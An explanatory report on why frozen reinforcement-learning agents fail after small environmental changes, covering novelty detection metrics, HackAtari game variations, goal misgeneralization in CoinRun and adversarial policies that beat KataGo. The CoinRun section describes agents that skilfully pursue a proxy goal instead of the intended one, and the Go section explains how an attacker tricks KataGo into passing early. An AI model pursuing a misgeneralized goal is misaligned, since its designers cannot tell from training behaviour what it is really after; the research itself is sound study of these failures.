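# How reinforcement-learning agents fail in unfamiliar situations, and how novelty detectors try to catch it

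## What an agent learns, and what counts as a new situation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It has produced programs that beat world champions at Go and at video games, and engineers have used it to steer balloons through the stratosphere and to control the plasma in experimental fusion reactors. In all of these cases, developers trained the agent before putting it to use and then froze it, so it stopped learning. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls this practice, in which the training often takes place in a simulator, "train-then-fix". A frozen agent cannot correct itself if conditions later differ from those in training, and its performance can collapse after a change that a person would hardly notice. Novelty detection aims to identify such changes automatically,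 early enough for an operator or a backup system to act.

In a small example, a wall splits a room of thirty floor squares into left and right halves. The wall has a locked door and, further down, a gap filled with lava. The agent starts on the left, where a yellow key and a blue key lie on the floor, and must reach a green square on the right. Only the yellow key opens the door, and stepping into the lava ends the attempt. The pieces come from MiniGrid, a set of grid puzzles for testing learning programs. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) extends MiniGrid with a way to change the rules partway through.

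The state is the full description of the situation at one moment, including which square the agent occupies, what it carries, and whether the door is open. The observation is the part of the state that the agent receives, which could be a picture of the whole room or only the few squares ahead. An action is a move the agent can make, such as stepping left or picking up a key. Each action leads to a new state and a reward, a number the designer sets in advance. In this example, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. In the training room they are all 0 or 1, because a step to the left always moves the agent left. On an icy floor, the same step might succeed eight times in ten.

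The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into a choice of action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the general loop: the agent keeps an internal state, the policy picks an action from it, the environment sends back an observation, and the agent updates its internal state. If every observation reveals the environment's true state, the internal state matches it and the problem becomes a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of the field. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode (one attempt from start to finish), usually with later rewards discounted: $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and $\gamma = 0.9$, a fourteen-step route has a return of $0.9^{13}$, or about 0.25, and a twenty-step route about 0.14, so training favours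 the shorter route.

### Where training constrains the policy

Thirty squares, three possible loads (no key, a yellow key or a blue key) and a door that is open or shut make at most 180 states. An agent on the fourteen-step route acts in fourteen of them. If it chooses well in those fourteen, its return is as high as it can be, and the training objective doesn't reward good choices anywhere else. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) points out that learning the best action elsewhere would even be wasted effort when the only aim is to do well in the training task. The agent does visit other squares early on, while its actions are still close to random, but it visits them less often as the policy improves.

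*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sorts states by whether and how an agent can reach them. On-policy states are those the trained agent passes through when it follows its own policy. Off-policy states are ones it could reach by acting differently, such as the far corner of the left half. Unreachable states are valid situations that no sequence of actions from the usual start can lead to. In the example, the agent can never stand on the right while the door is still locked, because lava blocks the only other way through. The task from there is easier than the one it learned, but the agent got no evidence about it in training. Witty and colleagues tested a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return of each available action. It chose badly in states only slightly different from its on-policy ones, even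 though nobody had picked those states to make it fail.

A policy stored as a table has a blank entry for any state the agent never met in training. A neural network is instead a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, which turns any input of the right size into a score for each action. A common last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{z_a} / \sum_b e^{z_b}$, where $z_a$ is the score of action $a$. If the scores for three actions in an unvisited square are 4, 1 and 0, the policy picks the top action with a probability of 94 per cent. The calculation doesn't measure how far the square lies from the training data, so a high probability doesn't show that the square is familiar. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) traces research on the problem back to the finding that image classifiers can be highly confident about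 inputs unlike anything they trained on. Agents that pick the action with the highest estimated return have another weakness, which *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls extrapolation error. Their estimates for unfamiliar actions can be too high or too low, and taking the maximum favours those that are too high.

A network can sometimes act well in states it has never seen, and an experiment by Weltevrede and colleagues helps show when. They built a cross-shaped grid with the goal at the centre and four training tasks, each with its own starting place and background colour. Along the best routes, the colour alone predicts the right action, so an agent can do perfectly in training while ignoring its position. An agent trained by a standard method failed when the colour was new. A second agent began each training episode with a random number of purely exploratory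 moves, so it learned to act from all over the grid under every colour. Colour no longer predicted the right action, and this agent coped with new colours. The result is an average over 100 training runs, but in a toy world built to demonstrate the effect. It suggests that wider experience helps when it breaks a false association, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will cope when something that never varied in training changes.

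### How one mistake leads to the next

An agent's errors affect what it sees next because, as Mittag and colleagues stress, the policy helps to generate its own future inputs. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, since mislabeling one photograph doesn't affect how it labels the next. If the agent, on its way to the door with the yellow key, steps down once instead of right, it lands on a square where training has hardly constrained the policy. Its next action is therefore more likely to be wrong too, and may take it somewhere even less familiar, a process called compounding error.

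The clearest theory of how mistakes compound concerns imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's recorded choices instead of learning from reward. Suppose the program has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step while it is on the expert's path and, in the worst case, never returns to that path after a mistake. The expected number of bad steps in an episode of length $H$ is then $\sum_{t=1}^{H}(1 - 0.99^t)$. This is about 0.5 for ten steps and 37 for a hundred, so an episode ten times as long has about seventy times as many bad steps. If mistakes stayed isolated, the figures would be 0.1 and 1. For small error rates, the number of bad steps grows with the square of the episode's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid this growth, even one that may act in the environment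 while it learns. In states the learner never visited, it has no information about what the expert would do, so its choice is arbitrary. Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which a small error grows exponentially with the length of the episode, up to a ceiling.

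These are worst cases, and many real tasks let a straying agent recover. The standard remedy, DAgger, comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how trainers let the learned policy run, ask the expert for the correct action in the states it reached, add the answers to the training data and train again. A reinforcement-learning agent gets something similar without this extra step, since it trains on the states its own choices produced, including those it reached by mistake. In the training room, it will often have learned to return to the route.

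This protection depends on the room staying the same. One of the changes that Balloch and colleagues provide makes the agent move two squares for every forward command. The agent in the example would then overshoot the square where it should turn for the key. It learned to correct such a slip by moving one step back, but that step would also cover two squares, so it would overshoot again.

### Three kinds of novelty

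From here on, "novelty" means a lasting change in the environment that the agent was not trained for. Such a change can occur in three places.

An observation novelty changes what the agent perceives while the rules stay the same. For example, a faulty camera might show the yellow key as blue and the blue key as yellow. A dynamics novelty changes what happens after an action, as when someone refits the lock so that only the blue key opens the door. An opponent novelty changes how another player behaves. For example, the right half of the room could contain a guard who ends the episode on contact and who walked the same loop throughout training. If the guard now waits behind the door, the room, the keys and the rules of movement are unchanged, but the agent's timing is useless. In a single-agent model, the guard's behavior is part of the transition probabilities, so opponent novelty is a special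 case of dynamics novelty. It is still worth naming separately because an opponent, unlike a lock, can look for weaknesses in the agent's policy.

A detector observes only effects, not the causes that the labels describe. If the keys lie in random places each time, the faulty camera and the refitted lock give the agent exactly the same experience. In both cases, it brings what looks like the yellow key to the door, and the door stays shut.

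Terms vary between papers. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) calls a change in observations a sensory anomaly and a change in dynamics a semantic anomaly. It adapts these terms from research on classifiers, where "semantic" refers to the labels of the data. Reinforcement learning has no such labels, which is one source of the confusion. Other papers use the terms visual and functional novelty. Balloch and colleagues count everything outside the agent's decision-making, including its sensors, as part of the environment. Below, this report uses the terms observation, dynamics and opponent novelty, even where a paper uses others.

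An observation, transition or sequence is "out-of-distribution" if training would rarely or never have produced it. The term is therefore relative to the agent's experience, whereas a novelty is a change in the world, and either can occur without the other. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that always crossed a room from left to right and so never saw the back of the door. When the researchers started the agent on the far side, the detector raised an alarm at the sight of the door, which had been there all along. Conversely, the lava in the example could become harmless, and the agent would keep taking the long way round without ever encountering the change.

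Harmless lava belongs to a class that Balloch and colleagues call shortcut novelties, which make a better solution available. They contrast these with barrier novelties, which make the best solution longer (a door that now needs two keys), and delta novelties, which leave its length unchanged (a door that needs a different key). A detector that relies on a drop in reward may detect a barrier novelty but will miss a shortcut, because the old policy still gets the same reward. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) adds that the agent can't see in advance that the door's key requirement has changed or that the lava is safe, so it has to encounter the change before it can be detected.

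A novelty also differs from a one-off anomaly. If the camera drops a single frame, the sensible response is to carry on, because the next frame will be normal and the policy is still sound. If the colours have swapped for good, the policy is unreliable from now on, and somebody should stop the agent or retrain it. Zollicoffer and colleagues build permanence into their definition for this reason. At the first strange step the two cases can look identical, so a detector has to gather evidence over several steps or else accept that some of its alarms will concern glitches. (Many papers, among them those of Nasvytis and colleagues and Mittag and colleagues, nevertheless say "anomaly" for lasting faults as well. Noise that is correlated over time is harder still, since each step may look ordinary by itself.)

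"Novelty" has another meaning in reinforcement learning. To make an agent explore during training, designers often give it a bonus for reaching states it has rarely visited. Murphy classifies these bonuses as intrinsic motivation, along with random network distillation, in which the bonus is the error one network makes in imitating another, fixed network on the current observation. The error is large for unfamiliar inputs and shrinks as the first network trains on them. Novelty detectors compute something similar but serve the opposite purpose. Exploration bonuses lead the agent to unfamiliar states so that it can learn from them, whereas in deployment the policy is frozen and unfamiliarity is a reason to distrust it.

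### The open-world learning problem

Much of the work on novelty goes back to a problem posed by Pat Langley of the Institute for Defense Analyses in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2019). An agent has an architecture that can use expertise to operate in a range of environments, and its expertise is good enough for that range. Sudden, unannounced changes in its environment then make it perform worse. From limited experience in that environment, the agent must work out when the changes happened and how to revise its expertise so that its performance is acceptable again. Langley's example is an underwater vehicle that knows its own stretch of coast and then enters a region with strong currents, distorted sonar and unfamiliar kelp that can foul the propellers.

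Langley assumes that the changes last long enough to be worth learning about, and that the agent must adapt faster than the world changes, which rules out starting again from nothing. Other agents' behaviour counts as part of the environment. Langley also assumes that the changes hurt the agent's performance, so a change that only opens a shortcut, such as the harmless lava, falls outside Langley's problem but inside that of Balloch and colleagues. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used a finer list of nine types of novelty in its SAIL-ON programme, on which Langley drew.

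Langley divides the work among four components. One performs the task, one monitors for mismatches between observation and expectation, one diagnoses which piece of expertise is at fault, and one repairs it. He doubted that reinforcement learning could do the repair, because it needed millions of repeated runs, which a physical vehicle cannot make. He proposed that experiments measure the time to detect a change separately from the rate of improvement afterwards, because a single score would not distinguish slow detection from slow recovery. Most detectors address only the first half of his question, the "when".

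Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent should keep learning after deployment wherever a reward signal remains available, so that detecting novelty becomes part of ordinary learning. Their examples are two large deployed systems. One is a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day, with 1.5 to 2 hours between deploying a model and collecting the data for its next update. The other is a ride-sharing service that matches drivers to passengers. In both, feedback is plentiful and a poor decision does little harm. Zollicoffer and colleagues object to relying on reward in high-stakes settings, because the damage may be irreversible by the time reward drops. For example, an agent that learns about lava from its reward must first step in it. Settings where a single error can do serious harm therefore still need a detector that raises an alarm before reward drops.

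### Measuring an alarm

A detector computes a novelty score at each step, which is higher when the evidence of change is stronger, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose five steps in the unchanged room produce scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. In another run, the lock has changed, and starting when the yellow key first fails, the successive scores are 0.35, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9.

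The false positive rate is the share of normal steps that set off the alarm. The detection delay is the number of steps between the first observable effect of the novelty and the alarm. Both depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | False positive rate | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 steps |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 step |
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 steps |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen novel step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. Four novel and five normal scores make 20 pairs. The novel score of 0.35 is higher than three of the normal scores, 0.6 is higher than four, and 0.8 and 0.9 are higher than all five. The novel score is therefore higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Guessing would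 give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it is the same for every row of the table, but it is useless for running one because, as Nasvytis and colleagues note, it gives no rule for when to raise the alarm.

Published numbers need care, because papers define false positive rate and delay differently. Nasvytis and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of normal episodes in which the alarm goes off, which is much higher than a per-step rate. If each normal step had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 63 per cent of hundred-step episodes would contain at least one. Scores on neighbouring steps usually move together, which lowers that figure, but the two rates remain far apart. Papers also start counting delay at different points. Suppose the lock changes at the start of an episode, the agent first tries the door at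 step 12, and the alarm comes at step 15. The definition above, which Zollicoffer and colleagues also use, gives a delay of 3 steps. Mittag and colleagues count from when a fault begins, which would give 15. They also treat an episode in which the alarm never sounds as if it had sounded on the last step, so their averages count a missed change as one detected late.

Lowering a detector's threshold makes it raise alarms earlier but also produces more false ones, so a short detection delay means little without the false positive rate. In one simulated balancing task with a mild disturbance, Zollicoffer and colleagues found that RIQN, an established detector, raised the alarm after about 6 steps on average, while their own took about 52. But on the undisturbed version of the task, RIQN had a false positive rate of 68 per cent, against at most 1 per cent for theirs. A detector with so many false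 positives will often raise an alarm soon after a change by chance.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how rare real changes are and on what each alarm triggers. If one episode in a thousand contains a novelty, a detector that catches every novelty but misfires on 1 per cent of normal episodes produces about ten false alarms for each true one. That may be acceptable if the response is to slow down for a moment, but much less so if a car pulls over each time. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore begin by choosing a tolerable false-alarm rate, which in their experiments is 1 per cent of normal episodes. They run the detector on normal episodes held back from training and set the threshold so that only that share of them triggers an alarm. They then measure how long the detector takes to raise an alarm after a real change.

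## Video-game agents when the game is slightly changed

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, have been a standard test of reinforcement learning for over a decade. The agent receives the screen image and responds with joystick moves. Researchers usually train and test an agent on exactly the same game, and agents tested this way have reached superhuman scores across the whole collection. These scores don't show how an agent would do if the game were slightly different. Atari-style games are much simpler than military wargames, but Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020), in *AI and Wargaming*, rate them as closer to wargames than StarCraft or Dota 2 in how much the scenarios vary and how a player wins.

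*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes games by altering the console's memory while they run, because their source code isn't public. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and writing 0 into all of them turns every car black. In *Pong*, a simple table-tennis game, the program makes the opponent stand still after each of its own shots until the agent has hit the ball back. It compares the ball's position on successive steps, and while the ball is travelling towards the agent, it keeps writing the opponent's old position back into memory. The black cars are an observation novelty, and the opponent that stops moving is an opponent novelty. Another change, which stops the cars, is a dynamics novelty.

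In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) enlarged the collection from 50 variations to more than 224 and compared agents trained with six methods on 17 games. Four of the methods, the deep Q-network (DQN) and its refinements C51, M-DQN and i-DQN, estimate the return of each action. The other two, PPO and IMPALA, adjust the policy directly. Each agent trained on 200 million frames of the original game, then played both the original and the changed version without further learning. The researchers also recruited people online and kept the data of 128 of them. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15.

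The table gives some of the results, with the score in the original game first and the score in the changed game second. The last column gives the score from playing random moves in the changed game.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 | −21 |
| Boxing: player's figure turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 | 1 |
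| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 | 1 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stop moving | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 | 8 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 | 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 | 126 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 | 202 |

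Small changes to a game sometimes lowered an agent's score sharply. Moving the shields in *Space Invaders* by three pixels cut the DQN agent's score from 4,173 to 475, although it lowered PPO's score only slightly. In *River Raid*, a flying game, new colours cut PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, well below the 1,476 that random moves earned. The effect also depended on which object changed. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, PPO scored 413 when all the bricks were red, slightly above its usual 391, but only 4 when the paddle and ball were red instead.

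Some changes raise or lower everybody's score, so Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play before comparing. If $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ the random score, and primes mark the changed game, the performance change is

$$\frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}.$$

In *Asterix*, where the player collects objects, one variation replaces Asterix with his friend Obelix. PPO's raw score fell from 8,588 to 5,594, a loss of 35 per cent. But random moves earned 2,062 points in this version, up from 219 in the original, and subtracting these from PPO's scores makes the loss 58 per cent. The same variation raised IMPALA's score from 3,543 to 240,218, but IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played, and the other methods generally lost more.

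### Doing worse on an easier game

An agent that fails at a harder game may fail only because the game is harder, so Blüml and colleagues mostly chose changes that should help people or leave them unaffected. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in one where extra police cars chase the player, and fell more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. Anyone who can cross a road full of moving cars can also cross one where the cars have stopped, so an agent that can cross only when the cars are moving has learned something narrower than how to cross a road.

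During training the agents always saw moving traffic and never rows of stationary cars, so they behaved almost arbitrarily in front of stationary cars. When the cars stopped on the road, PPO scored 8 and IMPALA scored 35. In a variant that stopped the cars at the edge of the road, PPO scored 39 and IMPALA scored 11.

However, a game that is easier to play can still be harder to learn. Delfosse and colleagues checked for this by training new PPO agents directly on the changed games. In Pong with the lazy opponent, an agent trained on the original game scored −12.6, while one trained on the new version scored 18.1. In Ms. Pac-Man the scores were 456 and 2,228. PPO could clearly learn these versions, so the original agents did badly because of what they had trained on. In Kangaroo without its enemies, the newly trained agents also scored 0. The player in Kangaroo earns points by punching monkeys,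 collecting fruit and climbing to a stranded joey. Without monkeys, an agent that starts out moving at random hardly ever earns a point, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The original Kangaroo agents probably never learned to climb to the joey, rather than forgetting how, because they could earn enough points by punching monkeys.

The human comparison also needs some care, because people kept learning while they played the changed game and the frozen agents could not. People may also have had advance warning, since the study's sample instruction page for Freeway told players that all the cars had stopped. The human players were beginners, and in the changed versions of Pong and Boxing, PPO's scores were close to theirs, but PPO had fallen to that level from near-perfect play. The study is good evidence that people cope better with these changes, but it doesn't separate what they already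 understood from what they learned while playing.

### Relying on a cue that accompanied success

In Pong, an agent can play almost perfectly by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height $e$ nearly always matches the ball's height $b$. An agent could therefore move its own paddle towards any mixture $wb + (1-w)e$, with $w$ between 0 and 1, and earn about the same reward, so training does not favour following the ball. If the opponent then stands still, the agent misses the ball by $(1-w)(e-b)$. This error is always zero only if the agent follows the ball alone ($w = 1$).

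DQN, PPO, M-DQN and i-DQN all scored between 18 and 20 in ordinary Pong, where a perfect score is 21. Against the lazy opponent, they scored between −15 and −18. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means the policy depends on something that accompanied success in training but didn't cause it. Colours can also become shortcuts, which would explain why a red boxer or a red ball hurt performance so much.

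Shortcuts are hard to find by inspecting the network. A common tool, the importance map, highlights the parts of the picture that most affect the agent's choice. For Pong agents it highlights the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a player who understood the game, but it doesn't show how the agent uses the opponent's paddle. The researchers had to break the link between that paddle and the ball and see how the score changed to find out.

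### Competent play towards the wrong goal

The Pong agents played badly once their cue stopped working, but agents can also keep their skill and pursue the wrong goal. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels in which a character starts on the left, jumps over obstacles, dodges monsters and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for collecting it. The researchers then placed the coin at random within the level. The agents still dealt with the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

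The paper separates two kinds of failure. In a failure of capability, the agent no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralization, it acts competently but appears to pursue a different reward from the one in training. "Goal" here is a description of behaviour, not a claim about what happens inside the network, and Langosco and colleagues turn it into a test. Let $\tau$ be the path the agent took. One hypothesis is that it was seeking some reward $R$, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule $d$ without seeking anything. Each hypothesis gives the path a probability:

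$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ is the weight given to each possible reward or rule beforehand. The failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, where the sums are manageable, a policy that walked neatly to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. One that got stuck had a probability of 0.07. For a game the size of CoinRun, the calculation is generally out of reach.

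The CoinRun agents might have been trying to move right or to reach the end wall, since either goal would fit their behaviour. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where an agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. Within the same agent, the policy had thus learned to use moving right as a proxy for reaching the coin, while the critic had learned to use being near the wall.

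Features other than position can also stand in for the goal. The team trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In another maze, where keys open chests and only chests earn reward, agents trained with too few keys kept collecting every key they could find when keys were plentiful, even while chests remained unopened.

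When an agent lacks the skill to play a changed level, it dies or gets stuck, and anyone watching can see the failure. An agent with the wrong goal still moves as smoothly as it did in training, so an observer has to know what its designers wanted it to collect. Testing it in the training levels doesn't help, because running right and fetching the coin produce the same paths there. The score can also be misleading, since an agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin and used that as a baseline. They consider wrong-goal failures potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

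### Training on many generated levels

The main remedy is to vary the game during training so that memorised moves and accidental cues no longer work. CoinRun came from this work. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels and tested them on levels they had never seen. In these experiments the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The table gives the percentage of levels completed by agents using the three-layer network common in Atari research and by agents using a deeper network from IMPALA.

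| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |

With the deeper network, the gap between training and new levels shrank from 33 percentage points to less than one. Randomly generated mazes, which required memory, needed far more training levels. The gap was still 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes and closed only with 128,000. Standard ways of discouraging memorisation, such as masking random parts of the picture, also helped when the agent had only 500 CoinRun levels to train on.

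Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the training ones, and with 500 they still did much worse on new levels in most games. The team also imitated the usual Atari set-up by training agents on a fixed sequence of levels. The agents became competent on the first several, but almost nothing they had learned carried over when the levels came in random order.

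Closing this gap doesn't make an agent safe against every change, because the training levels and the new ones come from the same generator. If the generator always puts the coin on the right, an agent can master any number of new levels and still run past a coin that is elsewhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent that learned the wrong goal even after training on 100,000 levels, over six times the largest fixed set in the table. The first agent in the cross-shaped grid of Weltevrede and colleagues had the same weakness on a small scale.

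A little variation in the relevant feature during training can make these failures less common. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. In a maze where the target was near the upper right corner, however, agents kept relying on location until the target area was made quite large. A designer also has to guess beforehand which feature might change. The 2023 paper describes an agent intended to remove the need for this guess. The agent keeps learning in the changed levels without any reward information, and the paper reports that it generalised to the correct goal.

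### Larger networks, world models and object-based inputs

Agents still fail these tests in 2026. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly. Researchers can now move the ladders in Kangaroo or turn a bonus into a penalty, which they couldn't do by changing the console's memory. PPO agents trained on 15 of the unmodified games mostly did worse on the modified ones. Even without a rule change, a policy trained on the original software can't simply be moved to the rewritten version of the same game, because small differences in the programming or the random numbers are enough to disrupt it.

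Larger networks help up to a point. On Procgen they learned faster and did better on new levels, although in the earlier CoinRun study the gains shrank as networks grew. IMPALA, which uses a deeper network than the other Atari agents, was the only one of the six methods whose average on the changed games stayed above that of professional human testers. But it is also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from size. World models might also help, because an agent that can predict the consequences of its actions could plan a new route. Blüml and colleagues mention Dreamer, an agent that plans in this way, but did not test it.

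Some of the tested agents received a description of the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture. These agents coped well with changes of colour. One that saw objects only as plain shapes scored 96 in Boxing whether or not its figure was red. It also kept a score of 12 against the lazy Pong opponent, while the pixel-based agent fell to −15. But it scored 0 in Kangaroo without enemies, as all the others did. SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees, were the most robust of the object-based agents, and their performance fell by less than 30 per cent in 9 of 15 games.

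Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the remaining weakness to how these agents receive positions. An agent given absolute coordinates has to learn what to do about an object five pixels to its right separately for every place on the screen. The researchers instead subtract the position of a reference object, usually the player's figure, from each object's position. Moving the whole scene by a distance $d$ then leaves the relative position unchanged, since $(p + d) - (p_{\text{player}} + d) = p - p_{\text{player}}$. When they shifted the picture, an agent with relative coordinates lost about 1 per cent of its score, the same network with absolute coordinates lost 50 per cent, and a pixel-based agent lost 88 per cent.

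On HackAtari variations of ten games, agents lost 4 per cent with relative coordinates and 30 per cent with absolute ones. The pixel-based agent lost only 7 per cent, far less than pixel-based agents lost in most of the games in 2025, so these variations were probably milder. The designers built the protection against shifts into the method, which assumes that another program has already identified every object without error. The method also depends on a person choosing a suitable reference object. In a game of tag, agents that measured positions from their own figure made 22.4 catches per episode, while those that used an irrelevant moving object made 0.7.

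## Superhuman Go programs against opponents unlike those in training

Researchers in the Atari experiments changed the game to create conditions the agent never trained for, but in a two-player game an opponent can create them just by choosing unusual legal moves. Go is a demanding test of this because the best programs play it far better than the agents in most other studies play their games. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. When a player fills the last empty point next to a connected group of enemy stones, the group comes off the board.

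### What self-play covers

KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learned by self-play, training on games against itself. Its neural network has two main outputs: the policy and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, a tree search uses both to explore how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Training adjusts the policy to match the moves the search ranks highest and the value to match the final result. A better network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to train on.

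In self-play, the agent always plays an opponent of its own strength, but that opponent also shares its habits. If the policy gives a kind of move a very low probability, neither side is likely to play it, so the positions that follow from it rarely appear in the training data. These positions are off-policy states, like the far corner of the room in the MiniGrid example, but in Go an opponent can steer the agent into them.

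An agent's results against itself don't reveal such gaps. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. It breaks even against a copy of itself, as any policy would. But an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, an average gain of 0.25 per round if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The most that any opponent can gain in this way is called the agent's exploitability. For a policy $\pi$ it is

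$$\max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - v,$$

where $u(\sigma, \pi)$ is the average result of opponent $\sigma$ against $\pi$, and $v$ is the result when both sides play perfectly, which is 0 here.

Training would soon correct an agent that plays rock too often, because the agent also plays paper often enough to be rewarded for it. A weakness can survive much longer if it shows up only after dozens of moves the agent would never make. Idealised versions of self-play provably reach a policy with zero exploitability, but training a neural network on a game with about $10^{172}$ possible positions has no such guarantee. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) therefore distinguishes superhuman play, which means beating people or strong programs, from perfect play, which means choosing an optimal move in every legal position.

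### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs called adversaries solely to beat KataGo. An adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. The researchers assumed that an attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights, and that those weights stayed fixed.

Freezing the victim turns the contest into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem for the attacker, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, had set out for simulated robots. The victim becomes part of the attacker's environment, just as the guard was part of the agent's environment in the MiniGrid room. If the attacker takes action $a_\alpha$ and the victim's policy $\pi_v$ chooses action $a_v$, the attacker faces the transition probabilities

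$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_v).$$

Wang and colleagues started the adversary's network from random weights and trained it in games against KataGo instead of against itself. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. During search, it used KataGo's own policy network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the finished program, so it first faced early versions from KataGo's training history. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers matched it against a stronger version or allowed KataGo more search.

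The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work for one data-centre chip), or 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

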